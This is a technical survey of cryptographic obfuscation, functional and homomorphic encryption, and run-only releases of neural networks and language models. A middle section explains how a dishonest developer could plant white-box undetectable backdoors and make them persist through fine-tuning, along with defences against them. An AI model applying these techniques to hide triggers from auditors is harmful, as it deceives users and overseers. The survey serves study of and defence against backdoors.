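LWE alone has not been enough for iO. Encryption based on LWE can hide a program and let the user compute with it, but the user must also be able to read the output. The developer therefore publishes extra information, which Hsieh and colleagues call hints, that lets the user decrypt the results. The hints depend on the same secrets that protect the program, so each new scheme has come with a new assumption that its hints reveal nothing more than the outputs.

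These assumptions have a poor record. *Counterexamples to New Circular Security Assumptions Underlying iO*, by Hopkins, Jain and Lin, gives counterexamples to two of them, one used in an iO scheme by Romain Gay and Rafael Pass and the other in a scheme by Hoeteck Wee and Daniel Wichs. Jain, Lin and colleagues broke a third, the subspace flooding assumption. The counterexamples are weaker results than this attack because they show that an assumption fails for a specially chosen version of the scheme. The assumption might still hold for the version people would use.

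Researchers then turned to evasive LWE, a family of assumptions behind a more limited kind of obfuscation for programs whose outputs look random. Hsieh and colleagues found counterexamples to the versions that two recent constructions used. In *Simple and General Counterexamples to Evasive LWE* (2025), Jain, Mathialagan and colleagues presented a simple attack that rules out all "private-coin" variants, in which the random choices behind the hints stay secret. In *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE*, Agrawal, Modi and colleagues also attacked a variant that many cryptographers had considered safe, in which the random choices are public.

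Two papers from 2025 try to design hints that leak less. The hints of Hsieh and colleagues look random on their own, so an attacker who studies only the hints learns nothing. Earlier hints could satisfy an equation approximately, and the small remainder revealed something about the secret errors. The new hints satisfy their equation exactly, so they leave no remainder. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, likewise choose hints that are as random as they can be while still opening the right output. No attack on either paper's assumption seems to have been published, but both assumptions are less than two years old.

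Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) show in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that LWE, together with a method for obfuscating pseudorandom functions, would be enough to obfuscate every program. Researchers could then concentrate on this one class of functions, though nobody yet knows how to obfuscate it under standard lattice assumptions either.

### How Diamond iO works

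*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) relies on less tested assumptions to greatly reduce the computation required. Its scheme encrypts the program with FHE, as the 2013 candidate did, but uses a different method to ensure that users can decrypt only the intended result.

The user works with encoded bits. A bit m is encoded as roughly s(B − mG) + e, where s is secret, B and G are public matrices, and e is a small error. The user can combine these encodings to run a computation, and the final encoding belongs to a matrix that depends on the computation. The developer supplies the information needed to open results for only one such matrix, so this information does not open the result of a different computation.

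The developer must also let users encode any input without revealing s. Suegami's *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)* explained why the obvious methods fail. Using a different B for every possible input would make the file grow exponentially with the input length, while using the same B and s for all inputs would let a user subtract one encoding from another, cancel out B and find s.

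Diamond iO uses the same B but gives each input its own secret. The developer publishes two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1. To encode the four-bit input 1011, the user starts from a published vector and multiplies it by the first bit's 1 matrix, the second bit's 0 matrix, and the 1 matrices for the last two bits. Eight matrices cover all 16 four-bit inputs, and 128 would cover all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ 64-bit inputs. These multiplications replace the repeated encryption inside decryption that made the older route slow.

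The method directly handles only programs whose outputs look random. For any other program, the developer obfuscates a version that combines each output with a hash of the input, and the user then removes the hash. The security proof for this step uses the pseudorandom oracle model from the previous section, which leaves the same doubt about whether a real hash function can replace the oracle.

The lattice assumptions are a bigger worry. They include all-product LWE, which is new, and private-coin evasive LWE, whose general form the 2025 attacks ruled out. Suegami argued in the presentation that either rounding some of the results or fixing an honestly designed pseudorandom function in advance would prevent the attacks known at the time. Nobody appears to have broken Diamond iO itself, but its security depends on evasive LWE holding in the particular case it uses.

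### What the team has built

Suegami and colleagues' project, Machina iO, has also produced working code. According to the notes for *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a 2025 episode of the Zero Knowledge podcast, obfuscating a circuit with a 4-bit input can take over 6 hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A 4-bit input has only 16 possible values, so if the circuit returns one bit, all its outputs fit in two bytes.

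This looks worse than the 16-bit checker of 2014, but the two experiments used different schemes and security settings. The 2025 code was also incomplete. Suegami's slides listed these limits:

- The code encrypted a key built into the program, not the whole circuit.
- It supported only linear operations on the encrypted data.
- It left out the hash step needed to obfuscate ordinary programs.
- The team had found that it could not prove its first pseudorandom function secure.
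- The settings might have been too optimistic about security.

The code implemented the new method for encoding inputs exactly as the paper describes it. But it could not have obfuscated even a small neural network, because a network's weights are part of the circuit and almost every network needs non-linear operations.

The team could in principle use Diamond iO for only the small program in the 2013 design, but that program takes a proof as input. In their proposal, Suegami and Bottazzi write that lattice-based proofs are larger than 10 kilobytes (80,000 bits), while their code supported only a few input bits in June 2025. They also note that, for an L-bit input, some settings would have to grow on the order of 2^L to satisfy the security proof. They plan to ignore this requirement in prototypes, because settings too small for the security proof do not necessarily allow an attack.

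### A speed-up of 2¹¹⁸ in one step

In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Suegami and colleagues estimate that the new method makes the step that turns functional encryption into iO at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. That step now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the estimated time to run an obfuscated program. Almost all the remaining time is spent on decryption in the functional encryption scheme.

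The effect on the total running time is therefore far smaller. If both figures describe the same program and are close to the true values, the old step would have taken about 330 times as long as everything else combined, so removing it would make the program a few hundred times faster. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, published a month after the revision, Buterin calls Diamond iO's total running time "planetary" instead of "galactic". He considers Diamond iO infeasible today but perhaps only a few improvements away from practical use in some applications.

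The next target was a much longer input. *Machina iO*, a roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that runs the project, scheduled a complete test with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026. Another version of the roadmap allowed the team to present an estimate of the hardware and running time instead. There is no public sign that the team has completed the test. As of August 2026, PSE's blog listed no obfuscation posts newer than May.

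### Local mixing

Some researchers are trying to build obfuscation without lattices or most of the layers above. In *Obfuscation (Part III)* (August 2026), Vitalik Buterin says Diamond iO is still not viable to run and describes an alternative called local mixing. It adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles the gates, and repeatedly replaces small groups with different groups that do the same thing.

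This works best with reversible gates, which can run backwards as well as forwards. An AND gate turns 00, 01 and 10 all into 0, so a long random chain of such gates loses almost all information about its input. A reversible gate loses none, and the obfuscator can replace it with an arbitrarily long sequence of gates that has the same effect. Converting a circuit to reversible gates makes it larger even before any mixing. In Buterin's example, a circuit that adds two 2-bit numbers grows from 8 ordinary gates to 16 reversible ones.

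Local mixing has no security proof based on a well-known hard problem. Its supporters hope to build confidence in it as cryptographers did with hash functions, by repeatedly attacking and repairing the designs. They want to use AI to compress three decades of such work into a few years. Buterin calls this "a wild and risky bet", given how many earlier attempts to hide keys in published software have failed. Hsieh and colleagues note that no quantum attack on local mixing is known, but they warn against relying on security by obscurity.

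### The distance to a language model

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Since 17 bits are enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 130,000, we roughly estimate that a 1,000-token prompt contains 17,000 input bits. The 2014 checker accepted 16 bits and the 2025 circuit accepted 4.

An 8-billion-parameter model uses nearly all of its weights for each token, mostly in one multiplication and one addition each. With 8-bit numbers, a straightforward circuit needs about 320 gates for the multiplication and 160 for the addition, or roughly 500 per weight. The model therefore needs about 4 trillion gates per token, about 270 billion times as many as the 15 AND gates in the 2014 checker. Reading the whole prompt takes 4 quadrillion gates. Using fewer bits per number could cut these totals several times over, but that would hardly change the comparison.

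The length of the input alone would make the 2014 method impractical. When the password doubled from 8 to 16 bits, the file grew almost 18-fold. If it grew that much with every further doubling, a checker for a password as long as the prompt would take up about 100 billion terabytes. This estimate extrapolates far beyond three measurements, but it is for a program that only compares its input with one secret.

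The 2013 design is a fairer comparison, because the 4 trillion gates per token would run under FHE and only the small program would need to be obfuscated. That program would still have to read a proof of at least 80,000 bits, 20,000 times as long as the 2025 circuit's input.

Buterin sees some grounds for optimism in the history of short cryptographic proofs, which researchers turned from a theoretical curiosity into working tools after 2010. He hopes similar progress could cut one run of an obfuscated program to about a day on a powerful graphics processor, which he considers fast enough for many interesting applications. A chatbot that needed only one such run per answer would take about a day to reply, plus the time the model took to run under FHE.

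## Obfuscated neural networks and the backdoors they could hide

The obfuscators described so far turn one circuit into another, but developers train and release neural networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proved that anyone with an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator could apply it to a neural network and get a neural network back. It also proved that a dishonest developer could use the same process to hide a backdoor that nobody else can find.

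### From network to circuit and back

The conversion starts with a trained network that takes n inputs between 0 and 1 and returns a number in the same range. The developer compiles it into a circuit that keeps only the first k bits of each input, written as a binary fraction. With k = 3, for example, 0.7 becomes 0.101 in binary, which equals 0.625. The developer then obfuscates the circuit and converts the obfuscated circuit back into a network.

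The last step is difficult because a tiny change in the input can flip a bit. For example, the first bit changes from 0 to 1 when the input goes from 0.4999 to 0.5. The final network uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0, so its output cannot jump. It therefore gets the bits wrong for some inputs close to a boundary. To compensate, the network runs the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted versions of the input. It extracts the correct bits for at least n + 2 of them, so the median of the results is close to the right answer. Language models don't need the shifting or the median, because their inputs are tokens and need no rounding.

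### Precision and size

The rounding error depends on how sharply the network's output changes with its inputs. The proof assumes a limit L on this sensitivity, meaning that if no input changes by more than some amount, the output changes by at most L times that amount. In the mail filter from the first section, changing both inputs by 0.1 changes either score by at most 0.2, so L is 2.

Turning the network into a circuit adds an error of at most L/2ᵏ. Including the error from turning the circuit back into a network, the paper's bounds add up to at most 7L/2ᵏ. Each extra bit per input halves this bound, so high precision takes few bits. Keeping the error below 0.001 takes 14 bits per input if L is 2, and 33 if L is a million.

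The network's size is a bigger problem. The theorem guarantees only that the final size is polynomial in n, k and the number of gates in the obfuscated circuit. Cubic growth would satisfy that bound, and it would turn a million gates into 10¹⁸. The median step also needs a copy of the obfuscated circuit for each shifted input. A network for small 28-by-28-pixel images has 784 inputs, so it would contain 2 × 784 + 1 = 1,569 copies.

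Kalavasis and colleagues give no concrete sizes and call their constructions "purely theoretical". Two years later, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) still described constructions based on iO as "far from practical".

### Could anyone fine-tune the result?

Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that companies could avoid the cost of answering every query by giving users obfuscated models to run themselves, which amounts to a run-only release. They also expect obfuscation to stop others from using parts of a network as a starting point for new tasks.

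Their theorems do not prove that the converted network would resist fine-tuning. Its weights are still readable, so a user could calculate gradients and take training steps. But those weights would implement the gates of a scrambled circuit, and small changes to them would probably break the circuit's logic before the model learned anything useful. This is untested because nobody can yet build such a network.

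### A network that gradient descent leaves unchanged

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls a network persistent if ∇ℓ(w) = 0, where w is the list of weights, ℓ is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and ∇ℓ(w) is the gradient. Gradient descent, the step-by-step training that corrected the mail filter, therefore leaves a persistent network unchanged, however many steps the user takes.

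Their theorem states that for any network N there is a network N′ that gives the same output on every input and is persistent for every measure of error. N′ has one extra layer and is larger than N by at most a constant factor. Building it takes time proportional to the size of N.

The proof combines three copies of N with a final unit that takes a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose all three copies of the mail filter classify the message with one link and two exclamation marks as "ordinary", but the owner wants "spam". Changing any one of the copies' 12 weights, even by enough to flip that copy's vote, still leaves two votes for "ordinary", so the error does not change and the gradient for that weight is zero. The gradients for the voting unit's weights are also zero, because changing one of them slightly doesn't affect the result. Gradient descent would therefore never teach the voting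 version what a single filter learned in one step.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues meant this theorem as a warning. A dishonest developer could use it to keep a backdoor in place when a suspicious client tries to remove it with extra training.

### Changing it by other means

The theorem offers weak protection against fine-tuning because it depends on each copy casting a yes-or-no vote. If the copies returned scores and the last layer averaged them, every weight would affect the output a little and the gradients would reappear. Language models normally return probabilities, which vary smoothly, so a developer would first have to convert the model to return only definite bits.

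Those definite bits are also the main reason the gradient is zero. A unit that outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 below it usually gives the same output after a tiny change in a weight, so a network made entirely of such units has a zero gradient almost everywhere, even without the extra copies. The vote handles the remaining cases, where an input sits exactly on a threshold.

The theorem also covers only exact gradient descent on N′ as the developer released it, not training methods that use something other than the exact gradient, or changes to several copies of N at once. The main weakness is that N′ contains three complete copies of N in plain view, so a user can take one out and fine-tune it as usual. A user can also distill N′ as easily as N, because the two give the same answers.

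Obfuscating N′ would hide the copies, but the vote would then add no protection against fine-tuning. N′ computes the same function as N, so with enough padding, iO would make their obfuscated versions indistinguishable, and fine-tuning would work practically the same way on both. The practical training locks in a later section are designed for the more modest goal of making training slow or ineffective, rather than making the gradient exactly zero.

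### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside firm. The classifier does well in the bank's tests, but the firm secretly sells applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to guarantee approval.

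Let h be a model from an honest training procedure and h̃ a model from a procedure that plants a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester A,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ ε(n),

where n sets the strength of the cryptography and ε is negligible. The tester can therefore do hardly better than guess which kind of model it has.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can detect it by querying the model, and white-box undetectable if this remains true even when the tester can see the model's weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because a tester with the weights can also run any query.

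Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a developer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any model, provided that one-way functions exist. Querying the model won't feasibly reveal such a backdoor, but someone who reads the weights might still notice the components that implement it. They also have a white-box result, where the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who reads the weights, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered using obfuscation to extend this result but thought indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) too weak. The iO guarantee covers only programs that give the same output on every input, so it does not apply directly to a backdoored model and a clean one, which differ on the inputs that trigger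 the backdoor.

Kalavasis and colleagues found a way around this using iO and one-way functions. If honest developers obfuscate their networks before release, a dishonest developer can add a white-box undetectable backdoor to any network that meets the conversion's conditions. They extended this to language models by assuming that the key holder can hide a signal in ordinary-looking text.

The condition about honest developers matters because anyone could tell an obfuscated circuit from an ordinary model's weights. But if run-only releases relied on iO, every such model would be obfuscated, so a backdoored one would look like the others.

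### Trusting the developer

A run-only release therefore asks users to trust the developer. The better the obfuscation, the less an auditor can learn from the released file beyond what black-box tests would show, and those tests cannot rule out a well-made backdoor in any model. Letting an auditor inspect the original weights would only partly help, because in the scenario Kalavasis and colleagues describe, the developer adds the backdoor after training and just before obfuscation. The auditor would have to check that step too.

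People who use a model through a server already trust its developer in this way. Obfuscation leaves users worse off only compared with published weights, and even those can hide backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues showed how to backdoor a class of deep networks so that the weights follow almost the same distribution as honest ones, which means no tester can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as nearly the same. In a small experiment, the researchers altered a picture of an ankle boot, and the network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than to another boot.

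This requires a fixed random first layer and limits on how strongly the later layers can stretch or shrink differences, so it doesn't apply to language models as developers build them today. Obfuscation would extend the problem from special classes of networks to practically all of them. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a trainer can also use the hidden structure to prove, with only two queries, who trained a model, so the check would also work on a run-only copy.

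### Checking how the developer made the model

Users who cannot inspect a model might instead check how it was trained. The developer could give them a mathematical proof that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data, and such proofs can in principle keep the weights secret. For a run-only release, the proof would also have to cover the obfuscation.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss having the developer prove that it followed an agreed training procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof must also show that the developer's random numbers were honest, because in their white-box constructions the dishonest developer follows the training procedure faithfully and tampers only with those numbers. They note that the approach suits a provider that only supplies computing power but is much harder to apply when the provider contributes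 expertise. Developers of leading AI models choose the data and the procedure themselves and keep much of both secret, so users would have no agreed procedure to check against.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Users can also try to stop a backdoor from working without knowing whether the model has one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed adding random noise to copies of the input and averaging the model's answers, so that small alterations to the input lose their effect. This only requires querying the model. But a developer who knows how much noise users add can plant a backdoor that responds to larger alterations, and too much noise makes the model useless.

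Averaging a model's answers over nearby inputs has a further weakness, which Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) identify in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. A dishonest developer can corrupt the answers for a whole neighbourhood around a chosen input, so that averaging returns the corrupted answer. Goldwasser and colleagues instead query the model at random inputs, most of them far from the one in question. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

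They explain the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. If n = 100, only the last two digits count. To compute 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which is −15, or 85 modulo 100. The program then adds 87 and 85 to get 172, or 72 modulo 100, the correct answer. The program never receives 27 + 45 as an input, so an error planted there has no effect. At least one of the three calls hits another error in about 39% of attempts, so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

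Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do something similar for a model that predicts a nearly linear quantity. To predict the value for an input x, the user picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x. If they lie three and four steps from x and the model returns 10 and 12, the value rises by 2 per step, so the prediction for x is 4. Each input on its own is a typical random input, so a model that is accurate on average is probably right about both. The user repeats this and takes the median of the results.

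The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs, and the user needs no training data. But extending the line magnifies the model's ordinary errors by a factor roughly proportional to the number of inputs. A second method reduces this error growth somewhat if the noise in the real-world data is harmless. Other methods handle polynomials and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

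None of these methods needs the weights, so all of them would work on an obfuscated model. They also don't assume that the developer is honest, and users can check the model's average accuracy on a few samples. But they require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern of a known kind, and nobody knows such a pattern for the correct continuation of a paragraph or a computer program. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

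### Catching the trigger in use

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) used a game to study whether a user could at least recognise a trigger when it arrives. An attacker chooses a function, receives a random trigger, and produces a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original almost everywhere else. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which pair it received. The defender can read the function's full description.

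One defence trains a new model on the given function's outputs for random inputs, then checks whether the two outputs match on the suspicious input. Since the attacker changed very few outputs, the random sample will probably miss them, and the new model will predict the original function's output. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. The defence works efficiently for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples, and the defender needs only the given function's outputs.

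Another defence is faster but depends on reading the model. In a decision tree, a change that affects very few inputs must involve an unusually long branch. The defender follows a suspicious input through the tree and rejects it if its branch is too long. Obfuscation would prevent this check by hiding the branches.

For circuits in general, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists if iO and one-way functions exist. The attacker obfuscates both the original function and the backdoored one, and the defender can then detect the backdoor hardly better than by guessing at random, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger. The proof rules out a defence that works for all obfuscated language models, but because it uses specially built functions, it does not show that every such model is indefensible.

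The query-based methods with proofs behind them are also limited to functions simple enough to learn from a model's answers, and obfuscation protects very little about those functions. For a run-only release, a developer would need a kind of model that users can defend against backdoors but cannot learn. Christiano and colleagues found only artificial examples, and they list finding a natural one as a central challenge for further research.

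## Functional and homomorphic encryption: local computation with a key held elsewhere

An obfuscated program has to contain everything needed to run it, which is a large part of why obfuscation takes so much computation. A developer could instead keep one key and let the user's machine do the rest of the work. Functional encryption (FE) and fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) both allow this, and researchers have run neural networks with each. But they designed these systems mainly to hide data from whoever runs the model, while a run-only release has to hide the model from the user who runs it.

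### A filter for encrypted mail

A functional encryption (FE) key reveals only the result of one function on encrypted data. *Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption* (Ryffel, Dufour-Sans et al., 2019) suggests using such a key to filter spam. Alice gives her email provider's server a function key for the spam filter. When Bob sends her a message encrypted with her public key, the server learns its spam score but not its contents.

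The simplest practical schemes compute inner products, which means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The mail filter from the first section does this for each score. Its weights for "ordinary" are (1, 1), and a message with one link and two exclamation marks is (1, 2), so the score is 3. Panzade and Takabi (2022), in *SoK: Privacy Preserving Machine Learning using Functional Encryption*, set out a scheme that would work like this:

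- Alice picks a secret number for each entry, say 5 and 3.
- She applies the weights to her secrets, 1×5 + 1×3 = 8, and gives the server this 8 along with the weights.
- Bob picks a random number, say 4, and uses it to mask his message as 1 + 4×5 = 21 and 2 + 4×3 = 14.
- The server applies the weights to the masked numbers, 1×21 + 1×14 = 35, and subtracts 4×8 = 32, which leaves 3.

The real scheme hides most of these numbers as exponents. Bob can then mask his message without learning Alice's secrets, and the server can remove the mask without seeing 4, 21 or 14. The server gets g³ and has to find the 3, which is easy only because the exponent is small.

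The server needs the weights for the last step, so the function key includes them. The same is true of the more advanced scheme that Ryffel and colleagues built. Ordinary FE hides the input from the person running the model, but not the function. In a run-only release, the user already knows the input, and the developer wants to hide the weights. With ordinary FE, the user could therefore fine-tune the model as easily as if the developer had published it.

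### Hiding the function as well

Function-hiding FE is meant to keep the function secret too. *Function-Private Functional Encryption in the Private-Key Setting* (Brakerski and Segev) explains that how well this can work depends on who can encrypt.

If the encryption key is public, the holder of a function key can encrypt any input and learn the function's output, so encrypting (1, 0) and (0, 1) is enough to recover the two weights above. For larger functions this might reveal much less. But the function key and the public encryption procedure together form a program that computes f on any input. If that program revealed nothing except its outputs, it would be a virtual black-box obfuscation of f, which Barak and colleagues proved impossible for some functions. The public-key schemes that Brakerski and Segev describe cover only narrow families of functions, such as password checkers and inner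 products.

When the encryption key is secret, only its owner can encrypt, and a scheme can ensure that someone who holds many encrypted inputs and many function keys learns essentially nothing but the outputs. Brakerski and Segev showed how to get this from any secret-key FE scheme that handles general enough functions. The starting idea is to encrypt the description of f under an ordinary key k and issue a function key for a program that decrypts the description and runs it. Every encrypted input carries k alongside the message. Since FE hides everything in the input, the user can run f without seeing k. The finished scheme encrypts the description twice, under two different keys, because the security proof must keep the program working with one key while showing that the other reveals nothing.

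The underlying FE scheme can rely on learning with errors (LWE), or on one-way functions alone if the developer accepts lower efficiency. Both assumptions are much safer than the recent lattice assumptions behind indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

The disadvantage is that the user has to send every prompt to the developer for encryption. The developer can't avoid this by giving the user the encryption key, because in this scheme that key includes k, which would unlock the weights.

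### Reusable garbled circuits

Requiring the developer's help with every prompt makes sense only if helping takes less work than running the model. Garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s, don't meet this condition. The developer gives each wire in a circuit two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and replaces each gate with a small encrypted table. A user with one label for each of a gate's inputs can decrypt the correct output label, but can't tell which bit it represents. The user gets the labels for one prompt and uses the tables to compute the result gate by gate.

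A garbled circuit is secure for only one input. Someone with the labels for both 00 and 11 has both labels for each input wire, so they can also run the circuit on 01 and 10. The developer would therefore have to garble the whole model again for each prompt, which takes more computation than answering the prompt directly.

*Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption* (Goldwasser, Kalai, Popa and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first garbled circuits that stay secure for many inputs. The construction encrypts the circuit and puts the key inside each encoded input, an idea that Brakerski and Segev later extended. The paper's FE scheme relies on LWE, and its encrypted inputs grow with the circuit's depth (the longest chain of gates between input and output) but not its total size. Doubling the width of every layer in a neural network roughly quadruples the number of weights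 but adds only a little depth, so a much larger model would not necessarily need much larger encrypted inputs.

One use of reusable garbled circuits is called token-based obfuscation. The developer publishes the garbled program once, then issues a token for each query. (A token here is an encoded input, not a piece of a word.) The user learns the program's output for that input and nothing else. The 2001 impossibility proof doesn't apply because the simulator in the security proof learns the output for each input before it must produce the matching token, whereas a simulator for ordinary obfuscation must produce the whole program in advance.

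The garbled file also need not be much larger than the original. *How to Compress (Reusable) Garbled Circuits* (Gentry, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2013) gives a construction in which the garbled circuit is the size of the original plus an amount that depends on the circuit's depth and the security level. Earlier constructions, including single-use ones, multiplied the size. These results describe how size grows, and the added amount could still be enormous for a deep circuit.

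For a language model, depth also affects how often the user has to contact the developer. If the circuit produces one word at a time, the user needs a new token for each word. A circuit that writes the whole answer needs only one token, but it is far deeper, so the token takes more computation to make. The developer would also see every prompt unless the two sides used another protocol to hide it. But the developer could limit how many queries each user makes, which would slow distillation, and could stop issuing tokens altogether.

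### From functional encryption to obfuscation

Users can remove the developer from this arrangement only if they can encode their own inputs without learning the key. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Functional Encryption* (Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan, 2015) showed that a strong enough public-key FE scheme makes this possible, and that the result is iO.

The obfuscated program uses the same kind of branching tree as the ideal obfuscation described earlier. To run the circuit on the input 101, a user starts from an encryption with an empty input and applies function keys one at a time, extending the input to 1, 10 and then 101. The last key then returns the circuit's output.

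This works only if the FE scheme is compact, meaning that encryption time doesn't depend on the size of the function later computed on the message. Each function key must perform the encryption for the next level. If encrypting took twice as long as running the next level's function, every level would be at least twice as large as the one after it. Over 64 input bits, that would multiply the size by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. A compact scheme keeps the encryption step manageable at every level.

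The security proof also has to work through all 2^L possible L-bit inputs. Small chances of failure add up, so the FE scheme must be far more secure than usual, which makes it slower. In the older conversion from FE to iO, according to Suegami and colleagues, the overhead relative to FE decryption grows at least as fast as L⁵, so doubling the input length makes it at least 32 times larger. In Diamond iO, this overhead falls in proportion to 1/L².

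Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan concluded that public-key FE of this kind is equivalent to iO. A developer therefore can't use it as an easier substitute for obfuscation, because anyone who has it can build iO.

### Neural networks under functional encryption

The FE schemes used on real models are much weaker. They compute only inner products or quadratic functions, in which each term multiplies at most two input values. Panzade and Takabi reviewed five machine-learning systems from 2017 to 2020 that were built on these schemes. All five used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and one also used census data. Four were neural networks with two to five layers.

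Ryffel and colleagues used their own digit images, drawn in two fonts. The encrypted part of their network reduced each 784-pixel image to 40 numbers, squared them and combined them into a few outputs. The remaining layers ran unencrypted on those outputs. On a 2.7 GHz Intel Core i7 processor, encrypting an image took 12.1 seconds and evaluating it took 2.97 seconds. The network recognised over 97% of the digits.

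Ryffel and colleagues could not encrypt more layers because functional encryption decrypts its result, and the next layer would need an encrypted input. The decrypted numbers also revealed more than the digit. With ten of these numbers, a second network could identify the font 93.5% of the time, so they reduced the number of outputs and trained the first network to conceal the font.

Training was even slower. A five-layer network from 2018 took 57 hours to train on encrypted images, compared with 4 hours on unencrypted ones. All this work protected the images, and Ryffel and colleagues left hiding the network to future research. Inner-product schemes are still used to protect data, for example in *Leveraging Functional Encryption and Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Traffic Forecasting* (2025).

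### Encrypting the weights

FHE can handle a whole network because each layer's output stays encrypted and can go straight into the next layer. Normally the user encrypts a prompt, a server runs the model on it, and the user decrypts the answer. *HE-MAN* (2023), a tool that works this way, keeps the weights secret only because the model never leaves its owner's machines. Keeping the model there may not protect the weights if the system shows users its intermediate results. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes such a system and warns that a determined client could extract the model.

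A run-only release would need to encrypt the weights instead, and the OML proposal in the next section considers FHE for this. For the mail filter, the developer would publish encryptions of the spam weights, 2 and 0. The user would multiply them by 1 and 2, add the results, and get an encryption of the score, 2. In a larger network, all the intermediate results from the first layer onward would be encrypted too, even if the prompt is readable.

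The user can't have the key that decrypts the model's output, since it would also decrypt the weights. So although the model runs on the user's machine, the developer has to decrypt every answer, and the model becomes useless if the developer goes out of business.

The answers can be decrypted without the owner seeing them. In *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2019), the result is encrypted under the keys of both the client and the model's owners. Each owner supplies part of the decryption, with added noise to protect their key, and the client completes it. Every owner still has to take part in each decryption.

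Encrypting the weights does not by itself stop a user from changing them. FHE allows any computation on encrypted numbers, so the user can add 1 to an encryption of 2 and get an encryption of 3 without being able to read either. *Fully Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning as a Service* (2021) discusses training with encrypted gradients, which would produce new encrypted weights.

The developer protects the model against fine-tuning by refusing to decrypt the outputs of a modified version. The developer must also refuse to decrypt the weights, which a user could submit in place of an output. Each decryption request would therefore need a proof that the encrypted result came from running the original model, as in the 2013 iO design. That design replaces the developer with a small obfuscated program, but nobody can yet build such a program at a useful scale.

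### What FHE costs in 2026

The latest measurements for language models use Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta published in 2024. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, ran all 32 of its main layers on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, built software that automatically divides the work among several processors. Both teams encrypted the prompt but not the weights, and timed the model processing 128 tokens of text.

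| System | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | one H100 | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | one RTX 4090 (a consumer card) | 133 seconds |
| | one H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| | eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| | eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |

These times cover only processing the prompt, and the model needs another pass for each additional token of its answer. *Cachemir* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the computation in those passes by reusing stored results from earlier tokens.

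An H100 can read all of the model's weights from memory in about 5 milliseconds, and processing such a short prompt without encryption should take little longer. Encryption therefore makes the model very roughly 10,000 times slower. *Towards Fast and Scalable Private Inference* (2023) put the slowdown from homomorphic encryption at 10,000 to a million times, so the best systems are now near the bottom of that range.

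Progress has been fast. THOR, a 2025 system, took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a language model about 70 times smaller, on one A100 processor. You et al. ran the same encrypted algorithm on an A100 in 24.6 seconds. Comparisons between other systems are less reliable. *A New FHE Benchmarking Suite* (Alexandru, Bergamaschi et al., 2026) notes that potential users still have no common way to compare systems. The suite's own machine-learning test also encrypts only the inputs.

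FHE may also affect answer quality. The type used here can only add and multiply, so developers replace a network's other operations with polynomial approximations. Fan and colleagues found that this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79. They ran that test without encryption, and their draft leaves the encrypted result blank.

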